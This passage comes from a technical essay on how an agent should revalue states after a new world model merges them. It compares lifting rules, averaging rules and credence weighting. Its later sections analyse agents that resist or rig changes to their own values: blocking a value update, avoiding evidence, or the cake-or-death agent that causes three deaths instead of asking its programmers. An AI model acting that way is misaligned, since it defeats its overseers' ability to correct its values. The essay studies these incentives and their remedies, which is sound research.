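that is, when the plain mean of the merged utilities is greater than s. The mean is therefore on the cheaper side of every surviving state. If the agent also multiplies each gap by its old credence in the merged state concerned, the same argument favours the credence-weighted mean. So an agent that wants to lose as little as possible still has to decide what counts as a loss, and that decision goes most of the way to choosing the rule.

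Position in the ranking may matter too. Can's *Weighted distances between preferences* notes that a disagreement about the top two alternatives may seem more serious, or less serious, than one about the bottom two, and characterises a class of measures that allow for this. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* makes a similar point about search results, where moving a highly relevant document should count for more than moving an irrelevant one. An agent that can usually bring about any state it likes acts only on the top of its ranking, so for it the order of M and RR hardly matters while LL is above both.

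The number of reversals also depends on how finely the old model divided its states. If it had split LL into ten states, all worth 6, by some detail the agent did not care about, the number would rise from 2 to 11. Splitting a surviving state this way does not change the median, but splitting a merged state can. In the example with C, having three versions of A in the old model would make the merged utilities 10, 10, 10, 1 and 0, which would raise the median from 1 to 10.

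### A rule for every possible merge

A new model may merge several groups of states at once, and an agent that wants a rule ready in advance doesn't know which groups those will be. Each new state stands for a set of old states ({A, B} for M, {LL} for LL), so the agent needs a way to rank sets.

Its ranking of the old states does not supply one. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) collects about twenty ways of "lifting" a ranking from single states to sets. One ranks a set at least as high as another if, for every state in the other set, it contains a state at least as good. Under this rule, M beats LL because A does. A mirror-image rule ranks a set at least as high as another if every state in it is at least as good as some state in the other. Under that rule, LL beats M because it beats B.

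Chang's motivating case is an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain when the options are described as lives saved, and a gamble on saving everyone when they are described as deaths. Chang explains that people rank the outcomes the same way in both versions but switch from comparing worst outcomes to comparing best ones. The paper proves that a change in the lifting rule cannot be reduced to a change in the ranking of single states. An agent that adopts a rule for merges therefore adds something new to its preferences.

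Economists have tried to narrow the choice by laying down axioms. Two of the best known are these.

- Dominance: adding a state that is better than everything in a set makes the set better, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes it worse.
- Independence: if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new state to both does not reverse their order.

Dominance and independence are each easy to satisfy alone. Equal-weight averaging satisfies dominance, because a new best member always raises the mean. But it violates independence, because adding B to both {LL}, with a mean of 6, and {A, C}, with a mean of 5.5, changes the means to 3 and 3.67 and reverses their order. The maximum rule satisfies independence but violates dominance, because adding B to {A} leaves the value at 10 when dominance requires it to fall.

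Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, proved that if there are at least six strictly ranked states, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of those states satisfies both dominance and independence.

*Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) gives a short version of the proof. It begins with the lemma that, under the two axioms, every set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. If a set has best member b and worst member w, then removing b leaves a set that can be built from {w} by adding better and better states, so by dominance it is better than {w}. Adding b to both shows, by independence, that the whole set is at least as good as {b, w}. Removing w instead shows in the same way that the whole set is at most as good as {b, w}.

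Now number six states from s₁, the best, to s₆, the worst, and ask how {s₃} compares with {s₂, s₅}.

Suppose {s₃} is better than {s₂, s₅}. If we add s₆ to both sets, independence implies that {s₃, s₆} is at least as good as {s₂, s₅, s₆}. The lemma lets us fill in the states between the best and worst members, so {s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆} is at least as good as {s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆}. But the larger set is the smaller one with a new best member, so dominance makes it strictly better, which is a contradiction.

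So {s₂, s₅} must be at least as good as {s₃}, and therefore strictly better than {s₄}. Adding s₁ to both sets makes {s₁, s₂, s₅} at least as good as {s₁, s₄}, and filling in again makes {s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅} at least as good as {s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄}. But the larger set only adds a new worst member, so dominance makes it strictly worse, and this answer fails as the other did.

This happens only with six or more states; with five, a suitable ranking exists. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the running example, which has four old states, but closely related results do. Barberà and colleagues prove that four states are enough if the ranking of sets may depend only on the order of the states and not on which states they are. Three are enough if independence must preserve strict preferences, not just avoid reversing them. In that case, dominance puts {s₁} above {s₁, s₂}, and adding s₃ to both puts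 {s₁, s₃} above {s₁, s₂, s₃}. But dominance also puts {s₂, s₃} above {s₃}, and adding s₁ to both puts {s₁, s₂, s₃} above {s₁, s₃}, which contradicts the first ranking.

Such conflicts are common and easy to miss. Geist and Endriss had a computer search the combinations of 20 axioms from this literature, for up to eight objects, and it found 84 impossibility theorems. One concerns four axioms that earlier authors had believed compatible.

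### How far the theorem applies to merges

Dominance and independence were not designed for merges. Geist and Endriss distinguish three things a set can stand for: possible outcomes, one of which will happen without the agent choosing it; a menu from which the agent will choose; and a bundle the agent will receive all at once. They adopt the first reading, under which both axioms are plausible. M fits none of the three, because it is a single state that the agent used to describe in two ways.

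Dominance still has some appeal for merges. If a state even better than A also turned out to be M, that would seem a reason to value M more. Independence is harder to motivate. It compares two sets before and after the same state joins both. But if one old state merged with both sets, they would all be a single state, with nothing left to compare. The axiom can only require consistency across different discoveries the agent might have made.

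The same observation shows that the theorem never applies to a single merge. The map f sends each old state to one new state, so the sets of old states merged into different new states never overlap. Dominance and independence apply only when the family of sets to be ranked contains both a set and the same set with a state added, and those two sets overlap. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Maly 2022) gives families of disjoint sets as an example of families that can always be ordered in line with both axioms.

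But satisfying an axiom means little if the axiom never applies. Maly and Woltran, in *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects*, point out that an agent that prefers LL to RR could still rank {RR} above {LL} without violating dominance, because the set {LL, RR} that would connect them is missing. They propose a stronger condition, "maximal dominance", which requires one set to rank above another if its best and worst members are at least as good as the other's, and at least one of them is strictly better.

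Within a single merge, the maximum and minimum rules both meet this condition, but averaging may not. Four merged states worth 9, 8, 7 and 0 have a mean of 6, while two worth 10 and 1 have a mean of 5.5, even though the pair has a higher maximum and a higher minimum. Since three of the four states are worth 7 or more, the fault may be in the condition rather than in averaging.

The theorem matters more to an agent that wants to fix one rule for all the discoveries it might make. It can avoid the theorem's result if it can exclude some of those discoveries. Maly reports that with six states, it is enough to exclude a single set, the one containing the two worst states. Excluding a set that contains both the best and the worst state would not help, because the proof never uses such a set.

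In general, it is hard to tell which exclusions are enough. Maly and Woltran prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given family of sets has a complete ranking that satisfies both axioms, so no known method is fast in every case.

For some natural families of sets, it is known whether both axioms can be satisfied. *Preference Orders on Families of Sets* (Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran, 2019) treats the states as points in a network and considers only sets whose members are connected. It uses the strict form of independence, the one that fails for three states when every set is allowed. If the network contains no closed loops, every ranking of the states extends to a suitable ranking of the connected sets. For example, an agent on a line of a hundred positions that is sure only neighbouring positions can turn out to be the same can satisfy both axioms however it ranks the positions.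 If the positions form a ring, only some rankings can be extended when the number of positions is even, and none can when it is odd.

The agent can also escape by leaving some sets unranked. Suppose it ranks one set at least as high as another only when both its best and worst members are at least as good as the other set's. Maly notes that this partial ranking satisfies dominance and ordinary independence on every family of sets. When the family includes all the non-empty sets, every other transitive ranking that satisfies both axioms includes all of this one's comparisons and adds more. In the running example, however, {A, B} has a better best member and a worse worst member than either {LL} or {RR}, so the partial ranking leaves M unplaced, just as discarding does.

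## Averaging the old utilities with equal weights

Since the agent must lose some preferences whatever it does, it might at least give the old utilities an equal say in the new one. Equal-weight averaging values the merged state at the plain mean. If n old states with utilities u₁, …, uₙ become one, then

v(M) = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.

This is what puts M at 5 in the running example, between LL and RR.

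### The case for equal weights

Equal-weight averaging treats A and B alike, because swapping their names doesn't change the result. The result also depends on both utilities. If the agent had valued B at 4 instead of 0, M would be worth 7 instead of 5, whereas the maximum rule would still give 10. The agent can use equal-weight averaging without probabilities, which helps if it never formed credences in A and B or no longer has a record of them.

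The plain mean is also the single number closest to the old utilities by a standard measure of error, the sum of the squared distances to each of them. For A and B, the error of a value x is (x − 10)² + x², which is 50 at x = 5, 68 at x = 2 and 100 at x = 0 or x = 10. With n merged states, the derivative of the error is 2(x − u₁) + … + 2(x − uₙ), which equals zero only at the plain mean.

This argument depends on squaring the errors. If the agent adds up the distances instead of their squares, every value from 0 to 10 has a total error of 10, so none is better than another. The argument also assumes that an error about A matters as much as an error about B. If the agent multiplies each square by its old credence in that state, the total is smallest at 2, the credence-weighted mean.

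One might defend the equal weights by the principle of indifference, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, gives possibilities the same probability whenever no evidence favours one over another. An agent with no evidence about whether it was in A or B would give each a probability of 0.5, so its expected utility would be 5.

The agent in the running example can't use the principle in this form, because it considered B four times as likely as A. The principle also concerns rival possibilities, only one of which is true, and A and B are no longer rivals. At most, it suggests by analogy that neither utility should count for more, because nothing in the new model favours one old description of M over the other.

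The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the principle of indifference is circular. The obvious way to explain "evenly balanced evidence" is as evidence that makes the possibilities equally probable, which is what the principle was supposed to establish. The analogy has a similar problem, because calling A and B equally good descriptions of M, for the purpose of valuing it, is already close to giving their utilities equal weight. Equal weighting also ignores the old credences, so if M inherits the combined credence of A and B, the agent's expected utility jumps from 3.4 to 4.9 at the merge.

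### The same ranking with different utilities

Suppose the agent had valued LL at 4 instead of 6. The old states would still rank in the order A, LL, RR, B, and M would still be worth 5. But M would now be better than LL instead of worse. Two agents that agree on the whole ranking of the old states can therefore rank the new ones differently.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, distinguishes ordinal scales, on which numbers show only an order, from interval scales, on which the unit and the zero point are arbitrary but the relative sizes of differences are not. His example of an ordinal scale rates air quality on five levels, from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent). He points out that 1, 7, 8, 15, 23 or 1.2, 6.5, 8.7, 205.6, 750 would do just as well.

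If unhealthy and excellent air turned out to be the same state, the unweighted mean of their utilities would be 3 on the first scale, the same as acceptable air. On the second scale it would be 12, between acceptable and good. On the third it would be 375.6, better than good. All three scales contain the same information, so the mean depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

An artificial agent could easily have utilities of this kind. If the programmer in de Blanc's account assigned the numbers by hand and only wanted A to rank above LL, the size of the gap between them may be arbitrary.

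The numbers in the running example also describe the agent's choices between gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms has such a utility function, unique except for its unit and zero point. Changing either one doesn't change where the plain mean falls relative to the old utilities. If the agent doubles every utility and adds 1, LL is worth 13, RR is worth 7, and M is still between them at 11.

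For such an agent, lowering LL's utility from 6 to 4 changes its preferences. At 6, it prefers LL to a fair coin toss between A and B, but at 4 it prefers the coin toss. Equal-weight averaging gives M the utility that the coin toss had, so M moves above LL exactly when the coin toss does. This removes the arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that M should have that utility, since the agent never regarded M as a gamble and the new model doesn't describe it as one.

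### Duplicate labels

Even with utilities of the right kind, the mean depends on how finely the old model divided its states. Suppose the old model had two labels for B, depending on whether particle 2 was spinning, and the agent valued both at 0 because it didn't care about the spin. If A and both versions of B turn out to be M, the value of M is (10 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 3.33, instead of the 5 it would be with one label for B. The agent's preferences and the new model are the same in both cases, so the value differs only because the old model listed B twice.

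With three labels for B, M is worth 2.5 and falls below RR. With two labels for A and one for B, it is worth 6.67 and rises above LL. In general, a labels for A and b labels for B give

v(M) = 10a / (a + b),

which can come as close as anyone likes to any number between 0 and 10. A programmer who chose the labels for convenience could have settled the rank of M without knowing it.

The principle of indifference has the same weakness. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book of unknown colour. It is either red or not red, so a naive use of the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. But the same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1. Dividing "not red" into separate colours changes the answer, just as dividing B does.

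If the old states form a continuum, the agent can't count labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, where the problem is to find the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Spreading the probability evenly over side lengths gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4, because a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot. An average of utilities also depends on this choice. If cubes of every size turned out to be one state, and each had been worth ten times its side length in feet, the merged state would be worth 5 with equal weights over lengths and 6.67 with equal weights over areas.

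The agent could remove duplicates by counting each distinct utility once before averaging, but then a tiny difference in an old utility could change the value of M by a third. The two versions of B would count as one, and M would be worth 5 again. If the agent had valued the spinning version at 0.01, however, all three utilities would be distinct and M would be worth 3.34.

A traditional fix for the principle of indifference is to apply it only to alternatives that don't divide further into alternatives of the same kind. For a merge, this means averaging over the finest states of the old model. That gives a definite answer when there are finest states, but it makes the value of M depend on the smallest details of a model the agent has just rejected. The mathematician John Milnor instead proposed an axiom for choice under ignorance which says that duplicates should make no difference, and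 this rules out the plain mean.

### The order of discovery

An agent may also merge states in several steps. Suppose it learns that A and B are one state and values that state at 5. Later it adopts a third model, in which this state and RR are also one state. If it averages again, the result is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4. If it had learned all of this at once, it would have averaged 10, 0 and 3 to get 4.33.

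The results differ because averaging in two steps gives RR a weight of 1/2 and leaves A and B with 1/4 each. The last state added gets as much weight as all the others combined.

| Order of discovery | Value of the merged state |
|---|---|
| A, B and RR at once | 4.33 |
| A with B, then RR | 4 |
| A with RR, then B | 3.25 |
| B with RR, then A | 5.75 |

This happens to be harmless in the running example, because LL is the only other state left and its utility of 6 is higher than the merged state's in every row. But if LL had been worth 5, which would not have changed the original ranking, an agent that first merged B with RR would prefer the merged state to LL, while the other three agents would prefer LL, even though all four started with the same utilities and ended with the same world model.

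### The Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem

The remedy comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proved in 1930, about which functions count as means. They considered a sequence of functions m₁(x₁), m₂(x₁, x₂), m₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) and so on, one for each number of values. Each function is continuous and strictly increasing in every value, does not depend on the order of the values, and returns x when every value is x.

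The remaining condition connects the functions to one another. If x is the mean of the first k values, then replacing each of those k values by x must leave the overall mean unchanged:

mₙ(x₁, …, xₖ, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ) = mₙ(x, …, x, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ), with k copies of x on the right.

The theorem says that a sequence meets all these conditions if and only if there is a continuous, strictly increasing function φ such that

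mₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = φ⁻¹[(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)) / n].

The agent transforms each value by φ, takes the arithmetic mean, and applies the inverse of φ to the result. Kiss and Shulman (2026) proved in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* that continuity follows from the other conditions, so we don't need to assume it.

The replacement condition identifies what went wrong in the two-step merge. The mean of 10 and 0 is 5, so the condition allows the agent to replace 10, 0 and 3 by 5, 5 and 3, whose mean is still 4.33. The agent that got 4 had replaced two values by a single 5. To avoid this, it can store with each state the number of old labels the state stands for. When a state worth v₁ with n₁ labels merges with a state worth v₂ with n₂ labels, the new state gets n₁ + n₂ labels and the value

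(n₁v₁ + n₂v₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

For M and RR this is (2 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 3 = 4.33, and the other orders of discovery give the same result.

The agent would still need the counts if it used a different average. Suppose it always counts a merged value once, and let m(x, y) be the value of merging two states worth x and y. If order doesn't matter, merging three states worth x, x and y gives the same result whichever pair merges first, so m(m(x, x), y) = m(x, m(x, y)). Since m(x, x) = x, this becomes m(x, y) = m(x, m(x, y)). If m is strictly increasing, then m(x, y) = y. The same argument with x, y and y gives m(x, y) = x, so no such m exists when x and y differ.

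An agent could settle for a rule under which raising an old utility never lowers the result but need not raise it. Marichal reports that the only continuous rules of this kind that treat the states alike fix some number α in advance and take the median of the lowest old utility, the highest old utility and α. With α = 4, merging A and B gives 4, and adding RR leaves the result at 4. Duplicate labels don't change the result either, and the minimum and maximum are extreme cases of such a rule. But the result is α whenever the old utilities lie on both sides of α, so M would be worth 4 even if A had been worth 10,000.

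The median reverses the fewest comparisons, but it fails the replacement condition. The median of 10, 0 and 3 is 3, but if the agent takes 5 as the median of 10 and 0 and replaces both with it, the median of 5, 5 and 3 is 5. An agent that uses medians would therefore have to keep the whole list of old utilities, because storing a count is not enough.

The Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem does not single out the plain mean. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, note that Kolmogorov and Nagumo said little about what φ should be. If φ(x) = x, the result is the plain mean. If φ(x) = x², it is the quadratic mean. The quadratic mean of 10 and 0 is about 7.07, which would make M the best state. If φ is the logarithm, the result is the geometric mean, which for two values is the square root of their product.

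Utilities have an arbitrary unit and zero point, and this settles which mean to use. With 1 added to every utility in the running example, the geometric mean of A and B is 3.32 and RR is worth 4, so M is worse than RR. With 10 added, the mean is 14.14 and RR is worth 13, so M is better. Nagumo proved that, of the means in the theorem, only the plain mean always keeps the same rank among the other utilities when the unit and zero point change.

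The history of the theorem suggests another way to see why φ should be the identity here. *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) connects the theorem to expected utility theory through the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a gamble. If someone's utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars, a coin toss between $10 and nothing has an expected utility of √10 / 2, the same as $2.50 for certain. This $2.50 is the mean of 10 and 0 with φ as the square root. In this example φ converts dollars into utilities, a step that is unnecessary when the values being averaged are already utilities.

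No choice of φ makes duplicate labels harmless. With two labels for B, the mean of φ(10), φ(0) and φ(0) is less than the mean of φ(10) and φ(0), because φ(0) is less than φ(10). Storing counts makes the result independent of the order of merging, but A and the two labels for B still give 3.33, instead of the 5 that A and a single label for B would give.

To keep the value at 5, the agent would have to split B's weight between its two labels, giving A a weight of 1/2 and each version of B a weight of 1/4, so the weights would no longer be equal. In *On Mean Values*, Aczél studied means of two values that may change when the values are swapped. Using a different condition in place of replacement, he proved that these means have the form φ⁻¹[pφ(x) + qφ(y)], where p and q are positive and add up to 1. His theorem allows any such weights, so the agent needs some other reason to choose among them.

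## Weighting the old utilities by prior credence

The agent's own credences are an obvious source of unequal weights. Before the merge it considered B four times as likely as A, so it could let B's utility count four times as much. Credence weighting gives M the utility that the agent expected to get if it was in one of the merged states:

v(M) = E[U | A or B] = (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 2.

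M is then the worst state in the new model.

Weighting by credence removes two problems of equal-weight averaging. If the old model had two labels for B, each with a credence of 0.2, M would still be worth 2. The order of discovery also makes no difference, provided that a merged state keeps the total credence of its ancestors. If M later merges with RR, the new state is worth (0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.7 = 2.29, the same as if A, B and RR had merged at once.

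### Jeffrey's averaging formula

The rule has a respectable source in decision theory. Savage's theory gives probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), gave both to propositions. Any proposition the agent can entertain will do, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum essay, lists "It rains" and "I will pick up the pen" as examples. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

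U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

With A and B in place of X and Y, this is credence weighting. So Jeffrey's agent already valued the proposition "one particle in each box" at 2 before hearing of the new model.

The formula rests on an axiom called averaging, which concerns only preferences. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who worked out the theory's foundations, states it in a talk also called *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998). If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers A to "A or B", and "A or B" to B. This rules out using the maximum or the minimum, since either would make "A or B" exactly as good as one of the two, but it allows every value strictly between 0 and 10.

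According to *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, averaging alone provides too little structure, and adding an axiom called impartiality yields probabilities and desirabilities of the standard kind. The axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and Z is a better proposition incompatible with both. If the agent is also indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z", then X and Y must be equally likely, because each lowers the desirability by the same amount when combined with Z. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer for every such Z.

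Preferences between propositions still don't fully determine an agent's utilities and credences. Suppose a second agent has utilities of 10, 9, 7.2 and 0 for A, LL, RR and B, and credences of 6/27, 12/27, 5/27 and 4/27. This agent ranks every proposition about the boxes as the agent in the running example does. Under equal weights, M is worth 5 to both agents, but it ranks above RR for the first and below RR for the second. Under credence weighting, M is worth 2 to the first and 6 to the second, and it ranks below RR for both. The two agents would choose differently between some gambles with known odds, but Jeffrey's theory doesn't assume that agents have preferences about such gambles. If they have none, only credence weighting gives M a definite rank.

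### Expected utility before and after the merge

The main merit of credence weighting is that merging the states leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. Expected utility was 3.4 under the old model. After the merge, M has the combined credence of A and B, 0.5, and the surviving states contribute 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4, so the new expected utility is 0.5 × v(M) + 2.4.

| Rule | Value of M | Expected utility after the merge | Change |
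|---|---|---|---|
| Credence weighting | 2 | 3.4 | none |
| Equal-weight averaging | 5 | 4.9 | up 1.5 |
| Maximum | 10 | 7.4 | up 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2.4 | down 1 |

Replacing the old states with M changes expected utility by the credence in M times the difference between v(M) and the credence-weighted mean of the old utilities, so expected utility stays the same only if v(M) equals that mean.

This jump in expected utility may not matter. An agent that uses equal weights could subtract 1.5 from all its new utilities, which would bring its expected utility back to 3.4 without changing its choices. A jump can do harm only if it affects a choice the agent makes before the merge, such as whether to look at the evidence for the new model.

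### Motives to seek or avoid the new model

Suppose the agent can read a physics paper that it knows will convince it. If it judges its options by the utilities it will have afterwards, then whether or not the paper is right, it would sacrifice up to 1.5 units of utility to read it under equal-weight averaging and up to 4 under the maximum rule. Under the minimum rule, it would sacrifice up to 1 unit to avoid reading it.

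Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that something similar happens to agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. In their experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent learns which career is right for it by asking a parent, and until then it gives each career a weight of one half.

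When both parents would answer "doctor", the agent learns not to ask. It goes straight to the money and values the trip at 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the trip is worth −0.1 under the reward function its parents would have given it. An agent that avoids the physics paper because it uses the minimum rule is in the same position.

An agent may also give up reward to get the answer it prefers. In a simpler version without the grid, the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by an extra 1. The agent asks the mother anyway, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be made to waste reward in this way by relabelling its reward functions.

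Credence weighting removes the motive in the running example, but only for an agent with the prospects described there. Suppose instead that the agent expects to get a dial that lets it choose any state. Its best option is worth 10 under the old utilities. If M is worth 2, its best option after the merge is LL, at 6, so an agent that judged by its later utilities would want to avoid the physics paper. With that much control, expected utility stays unchanged if M gets the highest old utility among the states it replaces.

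An agent that judges everything by its present utilities has no motive of this kind, because it never uses v to decide whether to merge. But it can still resist, because it predicts what it would do after the merge and scores the results at 10, 6, 3 and 0. Suppose it is certain of the old model and will soon choose between a green button that produces A, a red button that produces B, and LL. Without the merge, it will press green and get 10. After a merge under the maximum rule, it would press one of the buttons at random, which is worth 5 on average by its present utilities. Under the other three rules, including credence weighting, it would take LL, which is worth 6. So it resists the maximum rule most, which is also the rule with the largest upward jump. It would give up as much as 5 units of utility to avoid merging under that rule, and as much as 4 under the others.

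*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates such resistance with an agent that is undecided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right. By its present, evenly split values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects either answer with equal probability and will act on the one it gets, which is worth 1 on average by those same values. So it causes three deaths without asking.

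His remedy is to add constants at the moment of change. When the agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, it subtracts what it expects from v given the switch and adds what it would have expected from u had the switch failed. He proves that such an agent pursues only u before the change and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The subtraction of 1.5 above works in the same way. Since the device can be used with any value of M, the steadiness of expected utility is a weaker argument for credence weighting than it first appears. The device's drawback is that the agent will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for the smallest gain by its current values.

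### Weights that depend on timing and plans

Suppose the agent has a machine that, according to the old model, exchanges the two particles. It turns A into B and B into A, and leaves LL and RR as they are. After the agent has used the machine, its credence in A is 0.4 and its credence in B is 0.1, so credence weighting gives

v(M) = (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8.

M is now the best state instead of the worst, even though the machine did nothing according to the new model. Two agents with the same original utilities, the same new model and the same boxes disagree about whether M is better than LL if one adopts the new model a minute before using the machine and the other adopts it a minute afterwards.

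Plans have the same effect as actions because Jeffrey's framework treats the agent's own acts as propositions with probabilities. If the agent thinks it will use the machine with probability q, its credence in ending up with A is 0.1 + 0.3q, and M is worth 2 + 6q. M is then worth more than RR when q exceeds 1/6, and more than LL when q exceeds 2/3. The agent also had good reason to plan on using the machine, since by the old utilities using it would have raised the agent's expected utility from 3.4 to 6.4.

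An agent that foresaw the merge and judged by its later utilities could use the machine just to make M more valuable. One of Armstrong's constructions rules this out. It divides the possible worlds into sets and requires that nothing the agent does or learns before the change can alter the relative probabilities of the worlds within a set. The machine violates this requirement for the set that contains A and B.

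The obvious repair is to set the weights in advance. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, which the agent can't influence. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't change it. An agent facing a merge could likewise use its credences from a fixed date, or those it would have had if it had left the boxes alone. In the running example, either choice keeps M at 2 if the fixed date comes before the machine.

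Fixed weights also help when the formula is undefined. An agent that has looked into the boxes and seen both particles on the left has zero credence in A and in B, so the formula divides zero by zero. The agent may still need a value for M to decide whether to move a particle, and it could get one from its credences before it looked. But somebody has to choose the date or the default behaviour, and neither the agent's utilities nor the new model gives a reason to prefer one choice over another.

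### When the new model changes the probabilities

So far M's probability has been the sum of the old credences, but a new model may assign its own probabilities to the states. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four old states. Its expected utility is (10 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 4.75, and credence weighting values M at 5. Adding up the old credences gives M a probability of 1/2. Bose–Einstein statistics, the counting rule for identical bosons, instead gives each of the three new states a probability of 1/3. Expected utility is then (5 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 4.67.

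The agent would be mistaken to prevent this change by valuing M at 5.25. Suppose the new model had given M a probability of 0.01 and divided the rest equally between LL and RR. To keep its expected utility at 4.75, the agent would have to value M at 29.5, almost three times the utility of A, merely because M was improbable.

The drop from 4.75 to 4.67 comes from ordinary bad news about how often the agent can expect each state. The agent can sensibly set v(M) with the old credences and then apply the new probabilities. Credence weighting therefore keeps expected utility constant through the merge itself, though other things the agent learns at the same time can still change it.

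### No fact to be uncertain about

Jeffrey's formula was meant for an agent that does not know which of two propositions is true. The agent would be in that position if the particles carried hidden labels. In the running example they carry none, so the agent isn't missing any fact, and a weight of 0.2 on A doesn't seem to be the probability of anything.

A defender of the rule can concede this and rely instead on the propositions that both models contain, such as "both left", "both right" and "one particle in each box". The agent already preferred "both left" to "both right", and "both right" to "one in each". Credence weighting preserves this order, along with the agent's preferences about combinations such as "both left or one in each", as long as the credences stay the same. Equal-weight averaging reverses the preference for "both right" over "one in each". Every rule reverses some comparisons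 between the old states, but credence weighting reverses none between propositions that the agent can still express. On this reading, the agent has kept its old attitude to M, and the old credences matter only because they helped to form it.

This is a good reply and seems the best available, but it justifies less than it might appear to. The agent disliked "one in each" because it thought B more likely than A, and it now knows that this belief was about nothing. Keeping a preference after losing the only reason for it is consistent, but not necessarily sensible. The reply is most persuasive for an agent whose attitude to "one in each" came first, such as a person who had always disliked that arrangement and only later gave a theory of why. It is weaker for an artificial agent whose programmer assigned 10 to A and 0 to B directly, since that agent's value for "one in each" was only ever the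 output of a calculation.

The reply also works only if "A or B" in the old model means the same as M in the new one. It does in the toy world, but the translation is less exact in full quantum mechanics. There, as Bolker points out, an agent has preferences about subspaces of a Hilbert space (a space of possible quantum states) instead of sets of classical states. The smallest subspace containing both A and B also contains infinitely many superpositions that are neither. For two bosons, M is one of these, so even a firm attitude to "A or B" in the old model would not determine what M is worth.

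### Weights from the structure of the two models

An agent that distrusts its old credences could base the weights on how the states behave, as De Blanc's procedure for translating utilities does. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. A matrix Tˣ for each action x contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single matrix S contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

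The procedure searches for two maps. The map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and φ⁻¹ turns each old state into a distribution over new ones. (Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be a true inverse.) Together they should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition probabilities, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings after translation. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

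Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹).

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution, and D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible results. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q assigns less probability to results that are likely under p. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because the matrices in his printed formula have incompatible dimensions. The value of a new state is the mean of the old utilities, weighted by φ.

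De Blanc tried this on his example of a corridor that was thought to have four squares but turns out to have five. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. He ran a program ten times, starting from random maps and improving them in small steps, and published the best result. In that result, the ends of the long corridor correspond to the ends of the short one, and the middle square of the long corridor corresponds about equally to the two inner squares of the short one, so an agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to stand there.

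Reversing the example gives something like a merge. The agent believes there are five squares, worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from left to right, and learns that there are four. The criterion treats the two models symmetrically, so the published matrices also work for this problem, except that φ⁻¹ now translates the new states into old ones.

| New square | Weights on the old squares | Value |
|---|---|---|
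| 1 | 1 on the first | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 on the first, 0.715 on the second, 0.270 on the third | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 on the first, 0.283 on the third, 0.715 on the fourth | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1 on the fifth | 4 |

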